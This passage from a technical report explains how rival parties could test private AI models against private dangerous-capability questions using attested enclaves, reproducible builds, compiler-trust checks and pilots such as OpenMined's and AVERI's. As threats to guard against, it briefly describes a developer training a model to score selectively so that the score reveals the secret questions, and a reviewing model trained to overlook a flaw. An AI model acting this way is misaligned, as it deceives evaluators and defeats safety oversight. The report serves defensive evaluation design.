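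A shared enclave avoids the problem. The developer and the institute keep the expected measurement on their own computers, and the enclave needs only their public keys, which don't depend on its code.

The simplest solution for two enclaves is to run identical code in both. Each enclave requests a report on itself, reads its own measurement and checks that the other side's measurement matches. A setting chosen at startup determines which enclave holds the weights and which holds the questions, and this setting has to appear in the report. Imamura notes that every copy must include the code for all roles, even those it never uses. In the running example, both sides therefore hold the complete program, so neither can keep any of its code secret.

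The other common solution is a signed list. The programs contain only the public keys of people who may approve measurements, and each enclave loads the list of approved measurements after it has started. Apache Teaclave, an open-source platform, uses trusted auditors as the signers. The developer and the institute could instead require both of their own signatures. An enclave's operator might still load an old list that includes a program with a known flaw. To prevent this, each enclave can put a hash of its list in its report and connect only to enclaves with the same list. The research system Decent makes a similar comparison.

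*MAGE* (2020) removes the circularity without needing anyone's approval. Intel's SGX calculates an enclave's measurement step by step as it loads the enclave's memory, so *MAGE* can first hash each program without any list, then put these partial hashes in a table and load the same table last in every enclave.

The toy hash from the startup example shows why this works. Suppose program A has a partial hash of 418 and program B has 705. Hashing the table of these two numbers gives 663, the last three digits of 31 × 418 + 705. A's full measurement combines 418 with 663, which gives 621, and B's combines 705 with 663, which gives 518. Both enclaves have the table, so either can compute both measurements, and neither 621 nor 518 had to appear in the code. *Cerisier* (2026) includes a formal model of this method with two small enclaves that attest to each other.

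Imamura's solution gives each program enough information to reconstruct the other's source code, using the same technique as programs that print their own source code. The enclave rebuilds the other program and measures the result, which took just under seven seconds for a very simple enclave on Amazon's cloud. This would suit two parties who don't need to keep their code secret. MAGE needs only a partial hash from each program, so it also works when the code is secret, although the hash then identifies a program that the other side has never read.

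### Chips from different manufacturers

The handshake can work between chips from different companies. The May version of the IETF proposal *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (ed. Sheffer, 2026) aims to support any attestation technology and to let two parties attest to each other. When the chips come from different manufacturers, each enclave needs the other manufacturer's root certificate and software that can read the other chip's reports.

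Intel's and AMD's chips hash different things when they start a virtual machine, so the same software has a different measurement on each. An enclave therefore can't use its own measurement as the one to expect from an enclave on the other type of chip, even if their code is identical. MAGE would need a separate adaptation for each type of chip. A signed list is the easiest to adapt, because the parties can add one entry for each program on each type of chip.

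This matters most to the two rival states, China and the United States. Gu, Chen and colleagues built TLSLatch on processors from Hygon, a Chinese manufacturer. A Chinese enclave on such a processor could in principle attest to an American one on an AMD chip, but each government would have to accept reports that rest on a key made by a company in the other's country.

### Releasing secrets, updating and revoking

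One side's report has to arrive first, but it reveals little. It contains the program's measurement, the type of chip and its firmware version, which the parties have probably agreed on already. To protect both parties, neither should release any secrets until both appraisals have succeeded. TLSLatch enforces this rule on the sender's side by holding back outgoing data until the check is complete. It also has a mode with less overhead that checks many connections together at intervals, but the data may already have been sent by the time of the check, so this mode would be unsuitable for weights or dangerous questions.

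With a shared enclave, the developer might send its weights and then wait for questions that never arrive. The program can limit the harm by doing nothing until both sets of data have arrived, and by deleting what it has after a fixed time. The party that sends its data first then loses some time, but its secret stays inside the enclave.

Updates are harder because both sides have to approve each new measurement. If the programs refer to each other, changing one can also change the others' measurements. In Imamura's current system, a change to one program alters every program's measurement, and the operators have to restart the whole group. He shows how to limit this to the programs that depend on the changed one, but two programs that attest each other depend on each other, so a change to either still affects both. With a signed list, the parties replace one entry and sign again, and the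 unchanged program keeps its measurement.

If the developer proposes an urgent security fix to the scoring program, the institute must either accept new code before it has had time to read it or keep using code with a known vulnerability. Stopping the tests until the review is complete is the safe choice, but it lets either side cause delays.

Revocation means withdrawing trust from something previously accepted. The parties can remove a measurement from their list, and the manufacturer can revoke a chip's certificate. AMD's chips derive their signing key partly from the firmware version, so updating the firmware changes the key, and an appraiser can reject reports from outdated firmware because they are signed with the old key.

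None of this affects a connection that is already open. Gu, Chen and colleagues note that later requests on a TLSLatch connection rely on the original decision, even if the two ends have since changed their encryption keys. A week-long test could continue on a machine whose certificate the manufacturer revoked on the second day. The enclaves should therefore attest again at agreed intervals, though a new check cannot recover secrets that have already leaked.

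### Equal evidence, unequal exposure

Two valid reports can both depend on trust in a single company. If both enclaves run on AMD chips, anyone with AMD's root signing key could certify false keys and deceive both sides. Using two manufacturers removes this single point of failure, but each secret is still only as safe as the chip that receives it, and with separate enclaves the other party chose that chip.

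The party that houses the machine can also open the case and attach equipment to the circuits, and no report reveals this. *TEE Anchor* proposes a second proof, which shows that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organization where physical attacks are infeasible. This might satisfy a customer of a large cloud provider, but it gives much less assurance to an institute whose questions are held in the developer's building, because the developer is the organization the institute doubts.

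The parties also have different things to lose. If its questions leak, the institute can at least write new ones, but the developer cannot make stolen weights useless to the thief. If two states enter the same arrangement, the one with the more capable model risks more, and the one with the better laboratory for attacking chips has more to gain.

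## Reviewing each other's code before it runs

Both sides have to decide which measurements to accept before either can check one. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into three parts. Attestation identifies the binary, the machine instructions that the processor runs. Binaries are very hard to read, so people instead read the source code, the text that a program called a compiler translates into the binary. They then rebuild the binary from the source to confirm that the two match.

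### From source code to an accepted number

In the running example, the institute might write the scoring program and send it to the developer. The two sides would then go through roughly these steps:

1. The institute proposes a package with the complete source code and a build recipe, which names the exact compiler, libraries, operating system files and settings. Both sides hash the package to confirm that they have the same one.
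2. Both sides read the code. If either wants a change, they go back to step 1 with a new package.
3. Each side builds the program on its own computers.
4. Each side calculates the measurement that a chip would report for its build, and they compare the two numbers.
5. If the numbers match, both sides sign a statement that contains the measurement, the hash of the source package and an expiry date.
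6. Each side's appraiser refuses to release secrets to an enclave with any other measurement.

If the developer skipped step 3 and accepted a finished binary, reviewing the code would give it little assurance, because the institute could have compiled a different program. The recipe also has to cover everything the chip measures. For a confidential virtual machine, that means the operating system, the GPU driver and the scoring program.

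The package doesn't include the institute's questions. Harack and colleagues expect rivals to verify the testing infrastructure together while keeping at least some of the test data completely secret. Code that one side refuses to show can't go through these steps and needs other checks.

### Builds that don't repeat

Step 4 works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, tools and settings always produce the same binary, bit for bit. Many ordinary builds aren't reproducible. In the toy hash from the startup example, the scoring program's two bytes, 80 and 3, gave 483. If the compiler adds a third byte containing the hour of the build, a build at 2 p.m. hashes to the last three digits of 31 × 483 + 14, which are 987, and a build at 3 p.m. hashes to 988. Neither build contains malicious code, but a reviewer can't tell that from the hashes, since a line of malicious code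 would also change them.

Time is only one source of variation. A binary may record the location of its build folder. Two file systems may list the same files in different orders, which changes the order in which the compiler processes them. Some compilers generate random identifiers.

Wilde and colleagues tried to reproduce the measurements of 115 enclave projects, including products from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. For 88 of them, the developers had not published both the source code and something to compare a build with, so outsiders could not try to reproduce them. The researchers reproduced seven of the other 27 from public instructions and three more with information from the developers. In total, they could not reproduce 105 of the 115 projects (91%).

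When the researchers found the cause of a mismatch, it was usually mundane. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework gave the right measurement only when they built it in a folder with the same path as Microsoft's. The instructions for Gramine, a tool for running ordinary programs in SGX enclaves, named one version of Linux, but the developers had built the official release on another. Two products created a new security certificate during every build, so even their own developers could not have reproduced the measurement.

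The researchers also interviewed 12 developers, 10 of whom said they did not prioritize or consider reproducibility. One developer offered another view: "It's not a feature. It's an assumption."

The developer and the institute could probably do much better than the projects in this sample. About a quarter of those projects were academic, and the researchers reproduced none of them. Among the non-academic projects, they reproduced three of the seven that used tools designed for repeatable builds and three of the 57 whose build system they could not identify. These are small numbers, but a new program written for one purpose could use such tools from the start. Imamura did this for his enclaves on Amazon's cloud, where he pinned every dependency by its hash.

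If a build can't be reproduced exactly, the two sides can run it inside an enclave, which compiles the source and signs a report with the hashes of the source and the finished binary. *Kettle* (2026) contrasts this "attestable build" with a reproducible one: checking a signature takes less work than rebuilding, but the reviewer has to trust the chip. The reviewer also needs to know the correct measurement of the build enclave, so somebody still has to reproduce at least that program from source. *Attestable Audit* (2026) applies the method to source code that its owner keeps private. For two rival states, an attestable build would add another step at which a broken chip could produce a false result.

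### A compiler that adds code of its own

Even if both sides read the source, build it with the same compiler and get the same measurement, the program may contain code that neither has read, because the compiler could have added it to both builds. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler can do this in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

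Thompson described a compiler with two secret additions. When it compiled the program that checks users' passwords, it inserted a back door for the attacker. When it compiled a new version of the compiler, it inserted both additions into that version. The attacker could then delete the additions from the compiler's source code, because the compiler's binary would keep inserting them into new versions. Anyone who read the source code of the compiler or the password program would find nothing wrong.

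*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes and demonstrates a test for this attack. Suppose the institute has the source and binary of a suspect compiler, A, and a second compiler, T, from a different origin. It first compiles A's source with T. The result, A1, has different bytes from A's binary because T translates source code in its own way, but A1 should behave as A's source specifies.

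The institute then uses A1 to compile A's source again. The result, A2, should be identical to A's original binary, since both were compiled from the same source by a compiler that behaves as that source specifies. If A's binary contains Thompson's additions, A2 will not match it, because T never put them into A1.

The logic holds only under certain conditions:

- T must be able to compile A's source.
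- A's makers must have produced its binary by compiling A's source with A itself. If they used an older version, the institute has to repeat that step too.
- Compilation must be repeatable, so anything that breaks a reproducible build also breaks this test.
- T must not contain the same additions as A. It may have other faults, as long as they don't affect this source.
- The computer that runs the test must be clean, since a corrupted operating system could falsify the comparison.

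A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because some ordinary compiler defects also cause mismatches. A match shows that A's binary corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to read the source, and large modern compilers have millions of lines.

The test suits two parties who distrust each other because each can use its own T. The American government could use one compiler that it trusts and the Chinese government could use another, and neither would have to trust the other's compiler.

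### A decade of reading Huawei's code

The best real precedent for this kind of review is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, England, in November 2010. Huawei, a Chinese company, was selling equipment for Britain's telephone and internet networks, and the British government wanted to know how risky the equipment was. Huawei owned the centre, but GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, vetted its staff. According to Verdict, the minister Oliver Dowden said Huawei's ownership was meant to protect its intellectual property. A board oversaw the centre's work and published a report each year. The board's chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive.

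The HCSEC Oversight Board, in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), concluded that the centre had met its obligation to assure the government that any risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. But the board already knew of two problems that undermined the review. Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code for its products, and building the same product twice did not produce the same binary. In 2018, the board said that it could offer only limited assurance until somebody could trace the software in British networks back to the source that the centre had examined. Huawei had sent all the code again by December 2017, and every new package contained more than the old one. After a great deal of work on both sides, one of four pilot products could be built repeatably.

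No British operator managed to install that build, because it depended on versions of other software that their networks didn't have. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the board blamed Huawei's whole build process. Huawei's virtual build machines contained files left over from earlier builds. Some compilers were outdated and gave inconsistent results, and components with the same version number had different contents. More than eight years after the centre opened, the board could not be confident that the code its reviewers had read was the code running in Britain.

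Later progress was slow. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that the centre had matched eight product builds to their source, though each match was still a "bespoke project" and not a normal result of Huawei's process. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* again reported eight matched builds, this time for 2020, and recorded Huawei's commitment to do the same for all official releases of its carrier products sold in Britain from that December. It also found no overall improvement in software quality.

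The board's standard was weaker than the one attestation requires. It asked for "binary equivalence", which allowed the rebuilt binary to differ from Huawei's as long as the reviewers could explain the differences. An attestation measurement allows no differences. The developer and the institute would therefore have to match their binaries more closely than Huawei did even in its eight successful builds, although their program would be far smaller.

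The review was good at finding flaws. In 2018, the centre's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. That judgment covers only the defects the centre found, so it doesn't rule out a back door that the centre missed.

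The review also went in only one direction. If two rival states review a shared scoring program, each has to decide whether to disclose a flaw it finds. HCSEC normally told Huawei at the same time as the NCSC and the affected operators, but it could delay sharing the details when a flaw had national significance, and it did so in 2019. A state could keep quiet about a flaw to steal the other's weights. But its own weights pass through the same program, so they would be at risk if its rival had found the flaw too.

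American sanctions did more to end the arrangement than any finding in the code. They forced Huawei to redesign its products with different components, and in 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying some of them because it doubted it could still provide enough assurance. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* requires operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government has since closed the oversight committee and replaced it with arrangements inside its own departments, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

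Microsoft offers governments a lighter form of review through its Government Security Program, which has let approved governments read the source code of Windows and other products since 2003. In 2014, it began opening transparency centers, including ones near Seattle and in Brussels and Beijing, where officials can examine the code on Microsoft's premises. This protects Microsoft's secrets well, and the company can make the same offer to countries that distrust one another.

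Microsoft's centers probably provide weaker assurance than Banbury, where vetted specialists worked on one company's products year-round. Governments have published little about what they found at the centers, so outsiders can't compare the results. The centers also have the problem of matching source to binary, since an official who reads the code in Brussels still needs a way to show that it produced the copy of Windows on the ministry's computers.

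### What a reviewer can miss

The most obvious limit is the amount of code to read. HCSEC's specialists needed automated tools to analyze Huawei's equipment effectively, and they had to examine different code for each operator, even when the operators used the same product. In 2019, they faced five versions of a single 5G base station.

Much of the code in any product comes from somewhere else. One version of the software for a Huawei 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a free library for encrypted connections, in four different versions. A later release had six copies but still seemed to contain ten known flaws, some public since 2006. A scoring program may also use outside libraries, in which case a reviewer who reads only the institute's code has read a small fraction of what will run.

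The same base station shows how code can mislead a careful reader. Programs copy data from one part of memory to another, and a safe copying function first checks that the data will fit. Huawei's rules required safe functions, but the reviewers found lines elsewhere in the code that redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one. Anyone reading the main program would have seen only the safe name. The board thought that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

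A saboteur could use the same trick, or leave in a mistake of the kind honest programmers make every day. If the developer found one in the institute's program, it could not tell from the code whether the institute had put it there on purpose. The developer should refuse the code either way, but cheating carries little risk if a party that gets caught can apologize and submit a corrected version.

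Some code is closed to both sides, including most of the firmware in Nvidia's GPUs. A manufacturer could offer both a reading room like Microsoft's. The two sides would then need a way to show that the firmware they had read was the firmware in their chips.

### Less code, proofs and more readers

The simplest remedy is to have less code to review. The two sides could put all the code that uses the network or writes a result into one short program, and give the rest no way to send anything out. They could then read the short program closely and spend less time on the rest. But the operating system and the GPU driver enforce this separation, so both sides still have to trust them.

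Formal verification goes further than reading code. Researchers write a precise specification of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it for every possible input. For example, the first complete proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel of about 9,000 lines, was finished in 2009 and ran to around 200,000 lines. This method might work for a short scoring program, but nobody has proved anything close to a complete operating system with a GPU driver.

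A proof is especially useful between rivals because a small program can check it, no matter who wrote it. Its weakness is that the specification may leave something out. The two sides might prove that the scoring program outputs only a score, but forget to specify how long it may take. A malicious program could then leak data by varying the delay before each answer.

Harack and colleagues suggest developing parts of the verification software jointly or in the open. For joint development, they point to the American and Soviet technical teams that worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. Open development would also bring in other states, companies and independent researchers, who might notice something that both the United States and China miss.

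The same report proposes bug bounties, prizes for anyone who finds an important flaw. Paying only the first person to report each flaw would encourage early reporting, and the prizes could rise with each consolidated version of the software. The bounties would probably attract many independent researchers. They would do less to attract a state's own hackers, for whom a secret way into a rival's weights could be worth more than any prize.

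Open development also helps only those who install the fixes. Outsiders had already found and published the ten OpenSSL flaws that remained in Huawei's base station. In an attested system, each fix would require another round of building, comparing and signing.

### Reviewing with AI models

AI models can now do much of the reading. They can go through libraries that no human team would have time for, and they can trace what a function name really refers to, which is how a reviewer would catch a redefinition like Huawei's. Better tools have already helped reviewers. HCSEC improved its automated tools in 2019, and the NCSC attributed that year's rise in reported vulnerabilities partly to HCSEC's growing effectiveness.

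The same abilities help an attacker. Both sides hold the complete source of the scoring program, so either can use a model to search it for a way to steal the other's secrets. A model could also help write a flaw that looks like an honest mistake. Even if both sides have equally capable models, the attacker may have an advantage, because the reviewer has to find every serious flaw and the attacker needs only one.

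The models will often be unequal too. In the running example, the developer builds leading AI models and the institute does not. If the institute used the developer's model to review the developer's code, it would have to trust that nobody had trained the model to overlook a particular flaw. It could reduce this risk by using several models from different companies, much as Wheeler's test uses a second compiler. It could also plant known flaws in copies of the code and count how many each model finds. A model that finds 45 of 50 planted flaws is useful, but that result is little evidence that it would find flaws designed to escape it.

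Approvals also go out of date because AI models improve quickly. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and length means the time a skilled person would need. At that rate, the length would grow about sevenfold in a year. The figure doesn't measure how well models find deliberately hidden flaws, but it suggests that a program that withstood every available model in January might not withstand those available in December. The two sides would be wise to give their approvals short expiry dates and to repeat the review whenever a much stronger model appears, even if the code hasn't changed.

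## Testing a private model against private data

Once both sides have approved a measurement, they can run the test in a shared enclave. Suppose the institute has 500 questions, and the rule bans the release of any model that answers 100 or more of them correctly. The two sides would take these steps:

1. Each side commits to its secret. The developer hashes its weights together with a long random number and gives the institute the hash. The institute does the same with its questions and marking scheme. Each side also encrypts its secret with a key of its own and uploads the encrypted copy to storage that the enclave can reach.
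2. They exchange mock versions. The developer supplies a fake model with the same input and output format as the real one, and the institute supplies harmless questions in the same layout as the real ones. They use these to write and debug the scoring program.
3. Both sides review, build and approve the program. They also sign a settings file that contains the two commitments, the pass mark, the form of the result and the number of runs.
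4. One side starts the enclave. Each side sends it a nonce and checks the signed report, which contains hashes of the program, the settings file and the enclave's new public key.
5. Each side encrypts its decryption key and its random number with the enclave's public key and sends them to the enclave.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and the questions and recalculates both hashes. It stops if either hash differs from the commitment.
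7. The program puts the questions to the model and marks the answers.
8. The enclave sends both sides the agreed result in a signed report, along with the two commitments and the hash of the settings file. It then deletes everything and shuts down.

| Step | What the developer learns | What the institute learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A hash of the questions and the size of the encrypted file | A hash of the weights and the size of the encrypted file |
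| 2 | The format of the questions | The format of the model's input and output |
| 3 | The scoring program and settings | The scoring program and settings |
| 4 and 5 | Which program will receive its weights | Which program will receive its questions |
| 6 | Whether the questions match their commitment | Whether the weights match their commitment |
| 7 | How long the run takes | How long the run takes |
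| 8 | The agreed result | The agreed result |

The institute could estimate how many weights the model has from the size of the encrypted file. The developer can hide this by adding meaningless data to the file before encrypting it.

Both sides commit before they exchange mocks. Otherwise, a developer could look at the mock questions, train its model to do badly on anything in that format, and then commit to the altered model.

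The commitments stop the developer from substituting a less dangerous model and also stop the institute from swapping its questions. Otherwise, an institute working for a rival state might use easier questions so that a harmless model would exceed the limit.

In the toy hash from the startup example, the random number hides the weights. Suppose the weights are the number 264 and the developer's random number is 517. The commitment is the last three digits of 31 × 517 + 264, or 291. The institute can't test a guess at the weights, because every possible value gives 291 with some random number. But the toy hash also lets the developer cheat by swapping in the weights 265 and claiming that its random number was 646, since 31 × 646 + 265 also ends in 291. A real hash function prevents this in practice.

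In the design that Trask and colleagues published in 2026, the enclave host's one special privilege is being able to turn the enclave off. A developer that hosted the enclave and received the result first could shut it down before a bad score reached the institute. The program should therefore send both copies at once, and the two sides should agree that an interrupted run counts as a run.

Neither side gets separate proof of the deletion in step 8, but both have read the code that carries it out, and the hardware adds some protection. Trask and colleagues explain that the chip creates a new memory-encryption key whenever an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. Anyone who had copied the encrypted memory could no longer find the key on the chip.

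### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined tried out much of this procedure in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's private models. Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology problems, stood in for the institute's private tests.

Each organization set up a small cluster of computers running OpenMined's PySyft software, which held its stand-in secret and a mock version of that secret. The enclave ran separately on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where AMD's SEV-SNP protected the CPU's memory and an Nvidia H100 ran in confidential mode. Microsoft's and Nvidia's services checked the attestation.

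A researcher at either organization could study the mocks, write the test in Python and submit it with rules for its inputs, outputs and running conditions. Both organizations reviewed and signed the code, and a shared log recorded every action. The clusters then sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. Only the researcher who had started the run received the result, and the enclave shut down afterward.

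The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds (about 4%). People spent the rest of the time writing and approving the computation. Trask and colleagues, in their account of the pilot, treat this human procedure as the main thing to improve. Participants complained about having to deal with too much technical detail, and they wanted something like the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection.

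These timings are a poor guide to a real test. A leading model answering 500 questions would need far more computation, and reviewers with real secrets at stake would presumably take much longer to read the code.

The pilot also left out the hardest parts of the problem. The researcher could see the number, type and arrangement of the model's layers, which a developer would usually want to hide. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the pilot did not test large models or clusters of GPUs. Trask and colleagues warn that in clusters, the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. Nobody played a hostile participant. The published account doesn't mention commitments to the weights or the questions, so it is no evidence that the system would have caught a swap of either.

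### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system in which hashes of the model, the test code and the test data all appear in the signed result. Their system has three stages:

- The developer can load its full model into an enclave that compresses it. The enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
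- The developer and the auditor load the model, test code and questions into a new enclave. It runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps malicious code from interfering with the rest of the enclave, and publishes one overall result in a public log.
- When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks that its hash matches the one in the log, and sends signed evidence of this with each answer.

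The last stage shows whether the developer is selling the model that the institute tested. The eight steps above only identify the tested model.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could run the model only on CPUs. They used the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has eight billion weights, and compressed it by storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered multiple-choice knowledge questions, summarization and toxic requests. The table gives the accuracy on the multiple-choice test. A token is a word or part of a word.

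| Setup | Weights | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 4-bit | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 4-bit | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | 4-bit | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU | 16-bit | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave ran about 10% slower than an ordinary CPU and cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because it needed a larger machine. Compared with the GPU, it was about 110 times slower and cost about 48 times as much. The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but in the table that figure is for an ordinary CPU.

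Suppose the model's 500 answers averaged 200 tokens each. At these rates, the enclave would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80, while the GPU would take eight minutes and cost 12 cents. A government institute could easily afford either. Speed and memory are more serious obstacles than cost, since a leading model is far too large to run this way.

The enclave doesn't seem to have made the model less accurate. All three CPU setups ran the same compressed model. With 500 questions, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about 2.2 percentage points, enough to explain the differences between them. The GPU scored 7.5 points higher than the enclave, a gap Schnabl and colleagues attribute to the precision of the weights and the amount of text the model could take in at once. In a danger test, this error would favor the developer, because a compressed model might stay under a limit that the full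 model would exceed.

GPUs with confidential computing would remove most of these problems. Schnabl and colleagues think a version that used them might reduce the overhead to about five times. Trask and colleagues give a much lower figure for the H100, under 5%, but they take it from Nvidia and report no measurement of their own.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating a test on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that each reader can choose which attestation to trust. This would make the result more credible but put the secrets at greater risk, since one broken enclave would be enough to leak them.

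### Two real secrets in one enclave

On August 27, 2026, Isaac and colleagues announced what they called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud, with Intel's TDX protecting the CPU's memory.

Two evaluators tested it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed and covered subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined, the evaluators could not see Gemini's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the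 responses.

Trask and colleagues report three compromises. They had hoped to check that any hidden code could call only approved functions, but part of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and replacing it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew that nobody outside Google could inspect this code and accepted the risk. Outsiders also could not reproduce the enclave's operating system bit for bit, because the build uses private signing keys. The evaluators also relied on Google's own service to sign and verify the attestation report.

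Google supplied the model, the cloud, the operating system and the attestation service, so AVERI depended heavily on Google for its protection against Google. A nonprofit working with a cooperative company might reasonably accept this, but a state testing a rival's model should not accept the same dependence.

Under the design, the enclave releases only overall results, but in the pilot AVERI's staff decrypted the model's outputs and evaluated them. Trask and colleagues published no scores, running times or measured costs. The pilot is good evidence that two organizations can agree to put real secrets into one enclave, but it doesn't show how accurate or expensive such a test is.

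Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontiers Workshop Report 1* (2026) describes a June meeting on three "genuinely unsolved problems", including how to evaluate AI under confidential computing. Bennett Hillenbrand of MLCommons, who helped lead the session on that problem, is also an author of the report on Google's pilot. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both AI developers and the owners of test data, and it hopes to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

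### The argument for mutual privacy

All this takes far more effort than sending questions through a developer's ordinary interface. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside evaluation can't work well unless both sides have privacy, and that current methods neglect the evaluator's.

They define the problem with sets. In the running example, let P_D be the information the developer wants to keep private and R_I the information the institute requires from the developer. Similarly, let P_I be the information the institute wants to keep private and R_D the information the developer requires from the institute. A privacy problem exists if P_D and R_I overlap, or if P_I and R_D do. A mutual privacy problem exists if both pairs overlap.

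Evaluators need access to much of what developers want to protect. The institute may need a version of the model without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer will get a low score however much it knows. That is also the version the developer least wants anyone to copy. Evaluators can learn more if they see the model's internal calculations, its training data or the probabilities it gives to possible next words, but developers have commercial, legal or security reasons to hide each of these.

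The second overlap is less obvious, because the developer doesn't need to know the questions. But it needs some assurance that the institute is keeping to the agreed test and handling the model securely. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch what the institute does, which would reveal the questions.

An evaluator can't check whether a developer records the test questions, so the makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, kept two hidden question sets. They tested OpenAI's o3 model on the "semi-private" set and did not send the fully private set through the company's interface.

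Bucknall and colleagues say that evaluators may need to hide their methods as well as their questions. Software in Volkswagen's cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and speed, and changed how the emission controls worked. The company could do this because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

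Developers' bargaining power explains part of the neglect. Outside evaluations are mostly voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. Bucknall and colleagues add that a badly written legal requirement could give evaluators the stronger position and put the developer's model at risk.

The authors consider two objections. One is that secret tests escape scrutiny, so neither the developer nor the public can find errors in the institute's marking scheme. They reply that an official body could accredit evaluators, and that tests on less sensitive subjects could be more open. Commitments offer another remedy. After the test, the institute could reveal 20 randomly chosen questions and their marks, although it could never use those questions again.

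The other objection is that developers know their own models best and can help evaluators get more out of them. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behavior if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators deeper access and accept that they will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knows.

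The case for mutual privacy is strong for tests like the institute's, where the questions themselves are dangerous, and stronger when the two parties are states. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve national security information that could leak to the other party. For a test of whether a chatbot gives sound tax advice, public scrutiny may be more valuable than secrecy.

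Bucknall and colleagues also suggest replacing the enclave with a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires much less new technology, but both sides have to find someone they trust with their secrets.

### What a result gives away

Even if the enclave works perfectly, the result itself carries information. An output with n possible values can carry at most log2(n) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

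| Output from 500 questions | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| A separate pass or fail for each question | 2^500 | 500 bits |
| The total score | 501 | About 9 bits |
| One of three bands (low, middle, high) | 3 | About 1.6 bits |
| A single verdict | 2 | 1 bit |

An output usually reveals less information than the maximum it could hold. If everyone was already 90% sure that the model would pass, a pass/fail verdict reveals about 0.47 bits on average. Releasing the model's full answers, as in AVERI's test, can reveal far more. At 8 bits per character, 500 answers of 800 characters each would take up 3.2 million bits.

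Information can leak in both directions. Suppose a dishonest developer submits a model it has trained to answer correctly only when a question mentions anthrax. If the developer saw the mark for each question, it would learn which questions mention anthrax. If it saw only the total score, it would learn how many do, and if it saw only the verdict, it would learn only whether at least 100 do. The institute could also include questions meant to reveal the developer's trade secrets.

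Nobody could steal a large model this way. Weights that fill 100 gigabytes contain 800 billion bits, so even at 500 bits per run, leaking them would take 1.6 billion runs. But the key that decrypts the weights might have only 256 bits. A malicious scoring program that passed the review could hide the whole key in one set of separate marks, or leak it over at least 29 runs through total scores or 256 runs through verdicts. An institute that had kept a copy of the encrypted weights could then decrypt them. The developer can prevent a key from being leaked in pieces over several runs by encrypting the weights with a new key for each run.

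A run may reveal information beyond its agreed output. If the run can end at any time within an hour, and the host can see when it ends to the nearest second, the finishing time has 3,600 possible values and can carry almost 12 bits, which is more than the total score carries. The program can close this channel by always releasing its result at a fixed time, but this leaves an expensive machine idle for some hours.

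### Limits on repeated runs

Small leaks add up over repeated runs. If the institute runs the test with all 500 questions and again without question 17, the difference between the two scores shows whether the model got question 17 right, provided its answers don't vary from run to run. Repeating this for the other questions would eventually recover every mark. Choosing the questions more cleverly would reduce the number of runs, but at least 56 would still be needed because each total carries only about 9 bits.

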